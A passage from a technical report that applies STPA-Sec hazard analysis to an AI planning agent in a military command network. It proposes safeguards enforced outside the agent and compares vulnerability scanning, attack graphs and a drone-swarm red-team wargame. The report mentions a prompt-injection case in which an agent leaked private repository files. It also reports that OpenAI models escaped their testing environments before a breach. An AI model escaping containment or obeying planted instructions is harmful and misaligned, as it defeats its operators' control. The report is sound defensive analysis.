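The other cause was a delay in the launch station's status reports. Crews regularly test the system with a simulator that imitates an interceptor's flight computer. Earlier hazard analysis had found that commands meant for a test could reach the operational system, so the launch station reports whether it is connected only to simulators or to any live interceptor. If that changes, the fire control computer warns the operator and offers to switch to the matching mode. But the report takes a short time to arrive after someone connects a live interceptor, and until then the computer could send a test "fire enable" to a live launcher.

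No component failed in either case, and Pereira and colleagues point out that every part was operating exactly as intended. The track setting left the computer following a condition that was always true, and the delay left it with an out-of-date process model. The delay is an especially difficult case for anyone who judges a system by its list of safeguards, because it is part of a safeguard against the mistake it allows.

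Once the scenarios are written down, the remedies are fairly obvious. The software could refuse to let an operator deselect the last criterion. The launch station could discard any command marked as a test while a live interceptor is attached, since it has that information before the fire control computer does. The principle of putting a check in a component with direct access to the facts is also useful for the task force.

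### What the method leaves out about attackers

Both causes can arise without an adversary, but an adversary could also create them by changing a setting or delaying a status report. The handbook therefore tells analysts searching for flaws in a controller's decision rules to consider also whether and how an adversary could introduce each flaw.

In *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, Altawairqi and Maarek (2019) consider this sort of treatment inadequate. They argue that STPA helps analysts find the causes of a failed control loop but gives no guidance on intentional causes, which depend on the attacker's goals and abilities and the system's vulnerabilities. They say that STPA-Sec has the same gap. According to the 2020 paper that introduced the data-flow extension, Schmittner, Ma and Puschner had already made this complaint in *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for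 safety and security co-analysis* (2016).

The criticism is fair. Applying the handbook's question to the third row of the drone table yields only "an adversary could falsify the drone's position." It doesn't establish whether the task force's enemy could do so, or through which equipment. A team that includes a penetration tester will probably add those details, but a team of safety engineers may not.

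Altawairqi and Maarek propose adding attack-defence trees, diagrams with an attacker's goal at the top, the steps towards it below and countermeasures attached. The top level of their three-level tree lists the attacker's intentions without reference to the system. The middle level pairs each intention with each part of a control loop, and the bottom level lists the component weaknesses that would make those steps possible. For the task force, "cut off the outposts" would be at the top, "get convoys sent within reach of weapons by corrupting what the agent reads" in the middle, and the programs that accept outside reports at the bottom. The analyst can also attach a profile of the attacker's skills and motives to narrow the analysis.

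They illustrate this with the reported 2014 attack on a German steel mill, which left its operators unable to shut down a blast furnace properly. Fitting a method to an attack that has already happened is much easier than anticipating one. Using the profiles also means guessing about the enemy, which STPA-Sec was supposed to postpone, although Altawairqi and Maarek say that analysts should still consider other attackers.

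### Adding equipment and data

STPA-SafeSec, by Friedberg and colleagues, deals with where an attacker could get in. As Altawairqi and Maarek describe it, the analyst adds loss of integrity and loss of availability to the possible causes at each part of the control loop. The analyst then draws a layer of physical components beneath the abstract diagram, linking each loop to the equipment that carries it, and puts security and safety constraints on the same diagram to reveal conflicts between them.

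In the task force's diagram, a single arrow represents the drone orders sent by the planning agent. The component layer would show the machines that run the tool server and the sensor manager, the radio, and the receiver on the drone. Someone could alter an order at any of these, so analysts would know which equipment to examine for the fourth row of the drone table. The combined safety and security constraints would help analysts find security rules that create hazards. Locking an account after three wrong passwords is sensible for most staff, but on the account that suspends the planning agent, it could shut out an officer who needs to stop the agent. STPA-SafeSec still leaves analysts to work out the attacker's aims and abilities.

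The authors of the *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* were more concerned about information. Control loops leave out exchanges of data that control nothing, and a system can leak secrets without anyone giving an unsafe order. The extension keeps STPA's four steps but changes what the analyst looks at in each:

1. The analysts name losses and dangerous states as before, with confidentiality, integrity and availability as prompts and a general list of losses to choose from.
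2. They draw functions, such as encrypting or transmitting data, and the data passing between them, in place of controllers and control actions.
3. They ask how each function could be insecure because it does not run, runs under improper conditions or takes too long.
4. They look for causes in the function itself and in its surroundings, meaning its inputs, the way other functions call it, the computing resources it needs and its links.

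Yu, Wagner and Luo, who devised the extension, tried both methods on a system that unlocks a car by smartphone. Every loss scenario from STPA-Sec matched one from the data-flow analysis, which also found others. In one of these, an attacker occupies the computing resources that a function needs, so it finishes too late. STPA-Sec was better at showing in which situation a problem would matter, because many control actions share the same function. The researchers acknowledge that the same three people carried out both analyses, so what they learned from one may have shaped the other.

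The extension exposes a hole in the task force's own list. L-4 includes the capture of sensitive information, but no hazard covers it, because H-6 is only about equipment. An enemy who could read the planning agent's log would learn which valleys no drone was watching, and nobody would have sent an unsafe order. The analysts therefore add H-8: the task force has sensitive information where the enemy can read it. [L-1, L-4]

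### Joining false data to physical harm

Nuclear engineers have a simpler scheme for tracing how an intrusion leads to physical effects. *Using the Information Harm Triangle to Model Sequences of Unsafe Control Actions* (Maccarone, Hahn and Rowland, 2023) describes work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. In this scheme, a cyberattack can directly harm only data, by moving it away from its true or intended value. Physical damage follows only if the false data leads to a UCA. The triangle's vertical side represents data harm, its horizontal side represents harm to the physical process, and the UCA is the point where they meet.

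The purpose is to find independent defences against the data harm and the physical harm. In one example, an attacker changes a setting in the controller of a reactor's pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the cooling water under pressure, and feeds the operators false readings. The unsafe control action is that the heaters stay on after the pressure has reached its intended level. Limiting the ability to record the readings needed for the deception reduces the data harm. A relief valve limits the physical harm whether or not the operators have been deceived.

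Data harm also has a formula:

DH = DH_SP × *f* × Δ*t*,

where DH_SP is the harm from changing one setting, *f* is how often the controller operates and Δ*t* is how long the change lasts. Maccarone and colleagues used it to compare combinations of two UCAs in a simulated reactor, one slowing a coolant pump and the other freezing a steam valve. The pressure in the steam generator was normally 6.4 megapascals.

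| UCAs in the simulation | Final pressure (megapascals) | Time from first UCA to final pressure | Data harm, in units of DH_SP × *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump only | 0 | 1,360 seconds | 1,360 |
| Valve only | 5.6 | 267 seconds | 267 |
| Both at once | 0 | 1,412 seconds | 2,824 |
| Pump, then valve 900 seconds later | 0 | 1,360 seconds | About 1,800 |

Adding the valve order to the pump order increased the data harm but did not lower the final pressure further. The pump order alone brought the pressure to zero in the same 1,360 seconds, so the simulation offers little evidence that the valve made the pressure loss worse, although Maccarone and colleagues point out how quickly the pressure fell once the valve froze in the last case.

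The formula suits a setting that a controller reads many times a second, but it suits a headquarters poorly, because the agent there may read a false report once and a patrol may be dead an hour later. The paired defences apply better to a headquarters. The task force can limit false data by checking where reports come from, and can limit the effects of any that gets through by having the sensor manager refuse dangerous drone orders.

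The scheme's starting point is a weakness when it is applied to AI agents. An agent may give a dangerous order because of its own error or aims, even when its data is accurate. Defences on the data side don't help in that case, so protection depends entirely on the limits to what the agent's orders can do.

### When the controller is the cause

A compromised agent belongs in Thomas's Class 1, where the controller receives correct input but gives a wrong order. Thomas tells analysts to look for the reason inside the controller, in its responsibilities, decision rule, beliefs, interpretation of reports and current state. With ordinary software they can often find the faulty rule and correct it, as with the active tracks, but a language model has no written decision rule for them to read.

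In practice, analysts can write the same scenario for every UCA that the planning agent could commit. In this scenario, the agent has correct information but gives the unsafe order anyway, whether because of an attacker, an error or its own aims. The scenario usually covers a planted report too, because Class 1 allows other inputs to conflict with the correct one. For example, the trackers may correctly show a patrol under the drone while a false report places the drone elsewhere, and the agent acts on the false report.

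This scenario rules out relying on any safeguard that the agent itself has to carry out, such as a line in its prompt or a request to double-check its orders. These safeguards are still worth having because they make bad orders rarer in normal operation. Doshi and colleagues similarly note that using a second model to screen an agent's actions raises the chance of catching an attack, but a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once.

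An adequate safeguard therefore needs a component other than the agent to enforce it, using facts that don't pass through the agent. The agent must also be unable to edit the rules. Rules can change without anyone noticing, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists as a hazard that the hazard-analysis tool's governing rules, its "constitution", change between runs.

Refusing orders does nothing about an order that the agent withholds. For those entries, another controller has to notice the gap and act.

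### Three constraints for the task force

Inverting UCA-1 gives the rule that the planning agent must not send away a patrol's only drone. The rule is correct, but it is addressed to the component that the task force can't rely on. The analysts rewrite it so that another component has to do the work:

| Constraint | Prevents | Enforced by | Facts it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-1: Refuse any route or sensor mode order from the agent that would leave a patrol in a threatened area without a drone able to pick out people | UCA-1 | Sensor manager | Patrol positions, drone positions and sensor modes, threatened areas |
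| C-2: Forward the agent's truck routes only if they stay on roads that the operations cell currently lists as open | UCA-4 | Tool server | The operations cell's list of open roads |
| C-3: Release an engagement only if, in the last five minutes, the approving officer has viewed the target through a drone that an officer aimed | UCA-5, UCA-6 | Approval software in the fires cell | Who last steered the drone, when the officer viewed the video |

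C-1 requires a change to the control structure. The sensor manager doesn't receive the positions of patrols, so it needs a direct feed from their trackers. A drone still on its way must not count as watching a patrol. If two patrols need the only available drone, the sensor manager refuses the agent's order and passes the choice to the operations cell. Officers may have good reasons to leave a patrol without drone coverage, so the sensor manager should warn them instead of refusing their orders. The same data can also trigger an alarm for UCA-2, in which a patrol's only drone is in the wrong mode and the agent sends no correction.

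C-2 is the weakest of the three. It sits at the tool server because truck orders never pass through the sensor manager. A helper agent using an officer's account could avoid the check by sending routes straight to the cabs. Still, a list of open roads is safer than a list of forbidden ones, since a road that nobody has considered stays closed. The operations cell must keep the list itself, because if it copied the agent's summary of intelligence reports, the agent would in effect be setting its own limits.

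C-3 deals with the hamlet near the road, where the only evidence about civilians came from a camera that the agent aimed. Having an officer aim the camera takes the choice of time and angle away from the agent, though the officer may still fail to recognise a family in heat view. The five-minute limit exists because an approval that was sound at 14:00 may be wrong by 14:20. An outpost under attack may not be able to wait for an officer to steer a drone [H-7], so the commander should decide beforehand who may waive C-3 and record each waiver.

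These safeguards are controllers too, so they need their own loss scenarios. If a patrol's tracker stops transmitting, the sensor manager could treat the patrol as absent and release its drone. The safe default is to keep the patrol on record at its last known position until an officer removes it. The simulator problem also recurs in exercises. If the task force switches C-1 off for training, live drones could return to the agent's control before C-1 is switched back on. The sensor manager should apply C-1 to every live drone, whatever mode the headquarters is in.

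### From hazards to rules on tool calls

Doshi and colleagues go further than most STPA work in turning constraints into rules a program can enforce. In their example, a user enters a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues about the change, revealing what the appointment is for. There is no attacker, and both the rescheduling and the email are part of the agent's job.

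After identifying the losses and the behaviour that could cause them, analysts write requirements in ordinary language. For an agent that updates events and emails attendees, notification emails should contain only essential details, with nothing private unless the user has authorised it, and the agent should promptly notify everyone attending after any change. A program can't check words like "essential" and "promptly", so the analysts replace each requirement with a specification. People not attending an event may not see its details, anything the agent derives from those details is at least as restricted, and no email may contain data its recipient may not see. The agent must send each attendee one email directly after each update.

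The privacy specification controls where information can go, and the notification specification controls the order of actions. Checking both before a tool call runs requires more information than tools now supply, because the Model Context Protocol provides only optional hints. Doshi and colleagues propose that tools declare what they can do, how confidential their data is and whether their output is verified. A program outside the agent could then block private data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world, and could ask the user when a label is uncertain.

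The task force's C-1 translates well into a rule about order: the sensor manager passes a route order for a patrol's drone only after another drone has reported overhead. Labels on information could support C-3. An unverified intelligence report would carry a label, and any target coordinates derived from it would appear on the approval screen with the same label. But a single report can influence whatever a language model writes afterwards, so by mid-morning almost every proposal might carry the label, and officers would soon stop noticing it. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite research on tracking labels more selectively.

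The evaluation consists of a model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. The model represents the agent's steps, its tools and the messages between them, with labels attached. Without the rules, a search for leaks quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules and the required confirmations, it found none.

This proof covers only one small agent with three tools, and it depends on the labels being correct. It can't show that working software follows the rules. Doshi and colleagues planned to build a program that intercepts live tool calls, and to measure how many risky interactions the rules catch and how much users tire of requests for confirmation. Until someone publishes such results, the case for the approach rests more on its logic than on measured performance.

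They also prefer agents with a narrow task, because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. The planning agent's fixed menu makes it a reasonable candidate. But they add that safety-critical settings may call for agents with very little autonomy, or no agents at all. For engagements, the task force could delete the proposal from the agent's menu, which would remove its six gated pairs. The agent would still aim most of the cameras, so the fires cell would need the officer-aimed view in C-3 for targets the cell finds itself.

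## Comparison with analysis that starts from vulnerabilities

The sensor manager, the tool server and the fires cell's approval software enforce the task force's three constraints. Any of these programs could have a flaw that lets an order bypass a constraint, and a control diagram drawn from specifications would not show it. Security teams look for such flaws with vulnerability-centric analysis. Analyzing the same network both ways shows what each method would miss about a compromised planning agent.

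### The task force, analysed twice

Suppose first that a security team compares the software on every machine in the network with the catalogue of known flaws and correctly finds no match. The team has nothing to report about the planning agent, but the agent can still send 48 of the network's 76 order-unit pairs without approval.

The team looked for ways to make a program do something its makers did not intend, whereas the task force gave the agent those 48 pairs on purpose. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that when an attacker misuses an agent's authority, the outcome may be "formally authorized by the system's permissions" and still defeat the organisation's purpose. Doshi and colleagues cite a real case on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, in which planted instructions led an agent to read sensitive files in a private repository and publish their contents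 in a public one.

Now suppose that the sensor manager has a flaw. It checks a client's permissions against the label on an order, then carries out whatever the body of the message contains. Any client, meaning any program that sends it requests, can therefore disguise a recall or an emission order as a route order. The tool server also reads only the label, so it forwards such a message from the agent. The flaw opens 12 recall pairs and 4 emission pairs:

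48 + 12 + 4 = 64 pairs, or 84% of 76.

| State of the network | Result of the vulnerability scan | Pairs on the control diagram | Pairs the agent can really use without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known flaw | Nothing | 48 | 48 |
| Published flaw in the sensor manager | One flaw, with a severity score | 48 | 64 |

An analyst with only the diagram would miss a quarter of the agent's actual reach. The scan would be enough for a security team to learn that the sensor manager needs a patch, but they couldn't tell from the severity score that the flaw involves radars. Measuring the share of units the agent can task wouldn't reveal the change either, because the agent could already task every drone and radar in some way.

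Logging in as the agent and trying all 76 pairs would probably miss the flaw too, because the sensor manager correctly refuses the recalls when orders are properly labelled. Finding the flaw requires sending orders without proper labels, as penetration testers do. They may also be the only people who can find it before it is published, since a scanner that matches software against a catalogue finds only the flaws listed there.

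Once the team knows about the flaw, the hazard analysis shows what it could lead to. On the sample afternoon, three of the 12 recalls would take away a patrol's only drone. A route order could do the same, but constraint C-1 stops the agent from leaving a patrol without a drone that way. C-1 covers only route and sensor mode orders, because the agent was never supposed to have recall, so the flaw lets the agent bypass the safeguard. The analysts should rewrite C-1 to refuse any type of order from the agent that would leave the patrol uncovered, and the sensor manager should apply the rule to the order it is about to carry out instead of to the label.

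The emission orders create a new danger, because the agent could switch a radar back on after an officer had silenced it to avoid attack [H-5]. All four emission pairs could lead to deaths, so the number of potentially deadly pairs that afternoon rises from 16 to 23.

*Bounded Agents* calls its limit on what a compromised agent can reach a containment guarantee, but that guarantee depends on the program that enforces the limit. Here, that program would be the flawed sensor manager. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments before breaching Hugging Face in July 2026, so an agent can do more than its operators allowed.

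### More than a scan

Security teams have better tools than a plain vulnerability scan, so comparing a control diagram only with a scan is a little unfair to them. One such tool is the attack graph, which maps the actions an intruder could chain together to get from one foothold to something valuable. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) explains how administrators build one for Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers. They extract the accounts, computers, groups and permissions, then look for paths from an ordinary account to the administrator accounts that control everything. The links in these paths include badly set permissions as well as known flaws.

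An attack graph of the task force could show that a helper agent with an officer's account has 16 pairs that the planning agent lacks. If the graph included the permission settings of the tool server and the sensor manager, it could list all 48 of the agent's pairs, matching the diagram's count. But it would represent the route order for a patrol's only drone the same way as one for a drone over an empty road, and it would not ordinarily include the officer who fires a missile because of what the agent reported.

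*Agent Audit* (2026) presents a scanner that reads an agent's code and its Model Context Protocol settings, and reports problems such as excessive access to files, passwords left in the settings and unvetted outside servers. *AgentLens* (2026) argues that a scan that reads code without running it may report risks that could never arise in the agent's workflow or that its guardrails already block. An agent's behaviour depends on its written instructions, its planning and the course of a conversation as well as on its code.

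Scanners can also miss real flaws. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) tested established code scanners on the software that surrounds a model, including the parts that build prompts, write to memory and check permissions. The scanners found only 14–25% of the flaws in the benchmark. The same researchers built the benchmark and wrote additional rules to catch the missed flaws, so they had some incentive to include flaws that ordinary rules miss. Still, even a scanner that found 25% of such flaws would miss most of them, so a clean scan of the task force's tool server would be weak evidence that the server has none.

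### Three methods on a ship's ballast pump

Researchers have compared STPA-Sec with other security methods several times, but usually with methods that start from threats or component failures instead of a catalogue of known flaws. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues, 2022) applied the three methods to a simplified ship. A ship keeps its balance by taking water into its ballast tanks and pumping it out, and a wrong level can damage or sink it. In the model, a bridge controller collects readings from instruments such as radar and electronic charts and instructs an engine controller, which starts the ballast pump.

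The STPA-Sec analysis listed six losses and five hazards, then examined one control action, "start pump". It found 17 unsafe control actions: eight in which the engine controller gives the order, four in which it doesn't, two with the wrong duration and three with the wrong timing.

The figure of 17 overstates the results. Six of the entries are causes of a compromised engine controller (a person, a broken part or a hacker), with each cause listed once under "given" and again under "not given". Leveson and Thomas leave causes for the loss scenarios, and by that standard about 12 of the 17 entries are in the wrong place. The analysis did produce a useful requirement, a limit on how far the water level may rise or fall. This limit would protect the ship from a compromised bridge controller however the attacker got in, much as C-1 protects a patrol.

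STRIDE is an acronym for six kinds of threat:

- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else
- tampering with data or equipment
- repudiation, or denying that one did something
- information disclosure
- denial of service, which makes a system unavailable
- elevation of privilege, or gaining rights one should not have

Sahay and colleagues rated the impact and likelihood of all six threats for the bridge controller, the engine controller and the ballast pump's computer, and combined the two into a risk rating. Of the 18 risk ratings, seven were high, six medium and five low. None of the high ratings was for the pump's computer, even though a wrong water level could sink the ship. This is because the computer has no internet connection and an attacker would have to get through other systems first. The task force's launchers could get reassuring ratings for the same reason, although the planning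 agent can cause a missile strike without touching a launcher's software.

In the CORAS method, analysts choose the assets to protect, then draw diagrams that run from a threat, through the weaknesses it could exploit, to an unwanted incident and the resulting damage. In the ship's diagrams, the threats are a hacker, a crew member who makes a mistake and a component that breaks. The final diagrams add countermeasures, such as checking settings before a controller accepts them. Most of the content comes from a brainstorming session with experts. They rated a change of course or a collision as unlikely because the crew can see out of the window, but gave a wrong ballast level a medium likelihood because it could go unnoticed for some time.

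Sahay and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec revealed more hazardous situations at the design stage, but could not show how someone might compromise the engine controller. STRIDE was good at listing attacks but neglected physical safety. CORAS showed weaknesses most clearly but depended on its experts. They recommend feeding STRIDE's list of threats into the other two. They also say that none of the methods considers how easy a component is to attack or how skilled the attacker is, although their own STRIDE ratings considered both.

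These conclusions are sensible, but they mostly describe how the methods work. The same team carried out all three analyses, did not count the threats that only one method found, and did not carry out any attacks to test the predictions. The ship study is a good guide to what an analyst will find awkward about each method, but it is weak evidence about which method would protect the ship better.

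### Fault trees and digital orders

*Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) describes work at Sandia National Laboratories that compared STPA with fault tree analysis, which traces an unwanted event back to its causes. The US electricity industry's research institute sponsored the work and judged hazard analysis methods by criteria such as whether they could identify failures peculiar to digital equipment and rank the resulting risks. STPA was very good at identifying these failures and fault trees were poor at it, but the institute concluded that neither method could meet all the criteria alone.

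Sandia combined STPA with fault tree analysis. Analysts first use STPA to find unsafe control actions, then add those actions to an ordinary fault tree alongside failures such as a broken pump. Williams and Clark tried this on an invented but realistic system that supplies water to a nuclear plant's two steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The results were cut sets, each a combination of events that is enough to cause the loss of both generators.

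| What the cut set contains | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware failures only | 36 | 14% |
| Hardware failures and unsafe control actions | 120 | 47% |
| Unsafe control actions only | 100 | 39% |
| **Total** | **256** | |

The ordinary fault tree had found only the first 36. The 100 cut sets with no hardware failure are the most relevant to a command network, because in each one the system loses both generators while every pump and valve works.

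The jump from 36 to 256 overstates how much STPA added, however. Both generators must be lost, so the number of cut sets grows roughly with the square of the number of ways to lose one. The figures fit a case in which each generator has six hardware failures and ten unsafe control actions that could disable it:

(6 + 10)² = 36 + 120 + 100 = 256.

On that reading, STPA raised the ways to lose one generator from six to 16, which is still a large gain.

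Eight of the 18 digital components appeared in no cut set, so Williams and Clark suggest concentrating security resources on the other ten. A vulnerability scan cannot give this ranking. The eight are unimportant only to this loss, though, and a component unrelated to feedwater might still matter to another safety system.

The study tested less than its title suggests, because it did not compare the 256 cut sets with real incidents or estimate how likely they were. The combined method also leaves out STPA's last step, so it identifies bad orders that a controller might give but not how an attacker could cause them.

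### What other comparisons found

A study from the car industry gives some idea of how much STPA overlaps with a method that starts from threats. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) applied STPA to the systems that diagnose faults in a vehicle and update its software. It compared the results with an attack tree for updating a car's software through its diagnostic port, which had been made using a European method called EVITA. All ten attack methods in the tree matched at least one STPA loss scenario. The researchers add that they could trace each scenario back to a loss, whereas the attack tree came from experts' brainstorming. However, they were testing their own guideline and already knew what was in the tree.

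The *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* summarises two earlier comparisons. Wei and Madnick analysed over-the-air software updates for cars with both STPA-Sec and CHASSIS, a method that assesses safety and security together. STPA-Sec identified more hazards, but CHASSIS was better for tracing information through its life cycle in the system. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen found that STPA-Sec could overlook essential security issues and recommended combining it with a threat model based on data flows.

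Safety engineering offers a better-designed experiment. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) trained 21 students at the University of Stuttgart in STPA, fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part could fail and the consequences. The students then used the methods to identify safety requirements for software. STPA was the most effective and also the slowest. The students were looking for accidents, so the results may not carry over to security specialists looking for attackers. But the experiment measured time as well as effectiveness, and it separated the method's performance from its inventor's enthusiasm, which few of the other comparisons do.

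### A wargame with a drone swarm

The test closest to the task force came from the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham presented the results in March 2026 in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*. In the scenario, one person supervises a swarm of drones that watches the perimeter of a military base. The operator tells an AI agent what they want, the agent sends commands through a tool server, and a vision model reports what the drones' cameras detect.

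A Blue team of defenders used ordinary STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose safeguards. A Red team of attackers used a modified form. Red did not know how Blue had built its system, so it worked out what any system of the kind would have to do, such as planning a mission, avoiding obstacles and remembering what to report. It identified five such responsibilities, all of which existed in Blue's system. Red then picked the losses it wanted to cause and looked for ways to bring about unsafe control actions.

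Both teams named the same four losses but ranked them differently. Blue put death or injury first and loss of sensitive information last, while Red put sensitive information first. A headquarters that spends its security budget according to its own ranking may therefore protect its enemy's top target last.

The teams' hazards also largely matched, except that Blue did not list a drone becoming uncontrollable, which is a surprising omission for a system meant to control drones. The task force's list covers this hazard only partly. H-6 includes equipment outside the task force's control over enemy-held ground, but not an uncontrollable drone above the task force's own outpost.

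Red proposed 21 attacks:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the attack relevant to Blue's system? | 20 yes, 1 no |
| Had Blue anticipated it? | 10 yes, 11 no |
| Did it work? | 3 succeeded, 7 partly succeeded, 11 failed |

Three of the attacks aimed to cause the same unsafe control action, in which a drone gives no alert when an unidentified person is present. One failed because Blue had given its own troops a reliable way to identify themselves. Another succeeded because Blue had no safeguard against it. The teams couldn't settle the third on paper, and the verdict was that it needed a practical test.

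Walsh and colleagues conclude that system theory directs attackers' attention towards serious losses and that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks. They contrast this with earlier research at the institute, which found that people who test generative AI by attacking it tend to focus on the model and overlook the surrounding system and real-world harm. Red's high relevance score gives their first conclusion some support, because the team knew little about Blue's design but proposed only one attack that did not apply to it.

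The second conclusion is harder to judge. Blue anticipated ten of the 21 attacks, but no team used vulnerability-centric analysis on the same system, so we don't know whether that approach would have anticipated more or fewer. Twenty-one attacks is also a small number. They were not a random sample of possible attacks, but even if they had been, Blue's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 68%.

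Both teams used STPA-Sec, so they may have missed the same weaknesses. A weakness that neither team's prompts led it to consider would not appear among the 21 attacks, and the exercise would not record a failure. For the same reason, the teams' agreement on losses is weak evidence of completeness.

This single exercise shows that two teams could apply STPA-Sec to an AI agent that commands drones, and that a team doing so can miss a basic hazard and half of the attacks that a determined opponent thinks of. That gives a headquarters reason not to treat a finished analysis as proof of safety. The exercise can't show that a different method would have worked better.

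### No direct test of tasking reach

No published study appears to have tested STPA-Sec against vulnerability-centric analysis for identifying what a compromised AI agent could order. The studies that calculate an agent's reach do not compare the calculation with a security analysis. *SoK* surveys calculations based on networks, permissions and the authority an agent perceives itself to have. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* gives a worked example in which one agent's radius, the greatest distance between any two actions open to it, rises from about 0.05 to 0.22 when the calculation includes more than its direct actions. All influence between agents in that example is authorised, so the increase requires no flaw and a vulnerability scan would not detect it.

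*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It compares two ways of listing threats to AI agents, using a protocol that lets agents make payments. The researchers checked a threat catalogue based on MAESTRO, a framework that examines agents and their interactions, against STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to generate STRIDE threats for components and data flows. They ran the tool once on each of five versions of the payment system and got 124 threat descriptions. All 124 matched at least one entry in the catalogue, so the component-based analysis found no threats that the catalogue lacked.

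This suggests that an analysis of agents and their interactions need not overlook threats to components. The evidence is limited because a language model decided what counted as a match and both analyses used the same definitions, which the researchers admit may have increased the agreement. Neither method begins with losses or counts the orders an agent could send.

A proper test would not be hard to design. Several teams could each receive the task force's documents, a working copy of its network that includes the sensor manager's flaw, and the same number of days. Some would use STPA-Sec, some vulnerability-centric analysis, and others both. Each team would list every order that the compromised agent could send without approval, paired with each situation in which that order could kill someone. There are known to be 64 such pairs, so the organisers could count the pairs each team missed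 and those it wrongly included.

Judging by the worked example, teams using STPA-Sec alone would probably stop at 48. Teams using vulnerability-centric analysis might find the flaw but miss most of the 48, unless they built an attack graph from the permission settings. This is only a prediction, and one skilled penetration tester might change the result, so the organisers would need several teams for each method.

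### Using the two together

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe the difference between the approaches as one of strategy and tactics. (Young is the engineer who introduced STPA-Sec with Leveson.) Their slides on protecting an AI data centre from a hostile state put goals and losses first under strategy, and threats and technical controls under tactics. Strategy guides the choice of a design, while tactics assess a design that someone has already chosen. For the task force, the division of labour looks like this:

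| Question | Where to look for the answer |
|---|---|
| What could the agent order if everything worked as intended? | Control diagram and permission settings |
| When would one of those orders lead to a loss? | Unsafe control actions |
| Which officers would act on the agent's false reports? | Control diagram |
| How could an intruder get into the agent or alter its orders? | Scans, attack graphs and penetration tests |
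| Could a flaw get an order past a constraint? | Penetration tests of the program that enforces it |
| Which flaw should the team fix first? | Both analyses together |

Several teams have combined systems-theoretic hazard analysis with analysis that starts from vulnerabilities. *A New Look at Cyber Security for Nuclear Power Plants* (Williams, Wheeler and Turner, 2016) proposed using three methods in sequence and tried them on a hypothetical emergency water supply. STPA identifies unsafe control actions, fault trees show how these combine with equipment failures, and a red-team method then examines the combinations from the viewpoint of an attacker who wants the safety system to fail. Expertise in attacks is applied last, to targets the earlier steps have already identified.

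In *MISSION AWARE*, Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues (2017) connected STPA-Sec directly to public catalogues of flaws. They used the small reconnaissance drone and the War Room from the same research programme. After identifying the losses, hazards and control actions, they drew the drone's components as a graph and searched the catalogues for entries that might apply to each one. They identified the satellite navigation receiver, the radio and the camera as critical.

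Each catalogue entry then had a path up to the mission. For example, a flaw in the navigation receiver could spread to the drone's main processor and then to flight control. The path continued through a control action and a constraint to the hazard of losing control in an unacceptable area, and then to the loss of sensitive equipment or civilian lives.

Matching catalogue entries to parts is the least reliable step. Both flaws matched to the navigation receiver were in Android, the phone operating system, and would apply to the drone only if it had been configured in a particular way. The team deliberately kept them because the design was at an early stage and a false alarm would do little harm. On a network in service, with thousands of entries, false alarms would take a great deal of time to deal with.

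The task force could combine the approaches in four steps:

1. The analysts mark the orders that could get someone killed, starting with the 16 direct pairs from the sample afternoon.
2. The security team lists the programs, accounts and links that carry those orders or enforce constraints on them, and tests these first. For a drone route, the list includes the tool server, the sensor manager and the patrol trackers that C-1 relies on.
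3. For each flaw, the two groups decide which order-unit pairs it opens, and to which controller.
4. The analysts add the new pairs to the table of unsafe control actions, and check every constraint that the flawed program enforces.

The third step changes what the team fixes first. Suppose the canteen's server has a flaw with a severity score of 9.8 and the sensor manager has one that scores 6.5. A team that works down the scores would patch the canteen's server first. The third step would put the sensor manager first, because its flaw opens 16 order-unit pairs, seven of which could have killed someone on the sample afternoon, while the canteen's flaw opens none. The team should still check that an intruder couldn't reach the sensor manager through the canteen's server, and an attack graph is the right tool for that.

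If a headquarters is short of time and the commander hasn't yet decided whether to let the agent onto the network, the control analysis should come first, because 48 direct pairs may be too many even on machines without flaws. If the agent is already running on the network and the sensor manager's flaw is public, the patch should come first. It would remove 16 pairs in an afternoon, and the analysts could then start on the other 48.

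## Where defence organisations have used the method

Defence organisations and engineers working with them have published STPA work for 20 years, and it varies widely in how much it shows about their use of the method. An organisation carries out an official assessment of its own system to inform a decision. A thesis may analyse a real system without ever reaching the people who run it. A demonstration uses an invented or generic system to show how the method works.

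### The Ballistic Missile Defense System

One of the oldest official assessments, and the one with the most at stake, covered the US Ballistic Missile Defense System. By 2006 the Missile Defense Agency was creating this system by joining several weapons programmes that separate teams had developed over many years. The parts included sensors on warships, upgraded early-warning radars, ground-based interceptors with their own fire control, and a command and battle management element. Each programme already worked on its own safety, but joining them created new risks.

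The agency called its study, described by Pereira and colleagues, a "non-advocate" assessment, roughly one by people who are not there to defend the programme. Pereira was the agency's safety officer for the system and his co-authors worked for an engineering company, so the study seems to have been independent of the teams that built the parts, though not of the agency that owned the whole system.

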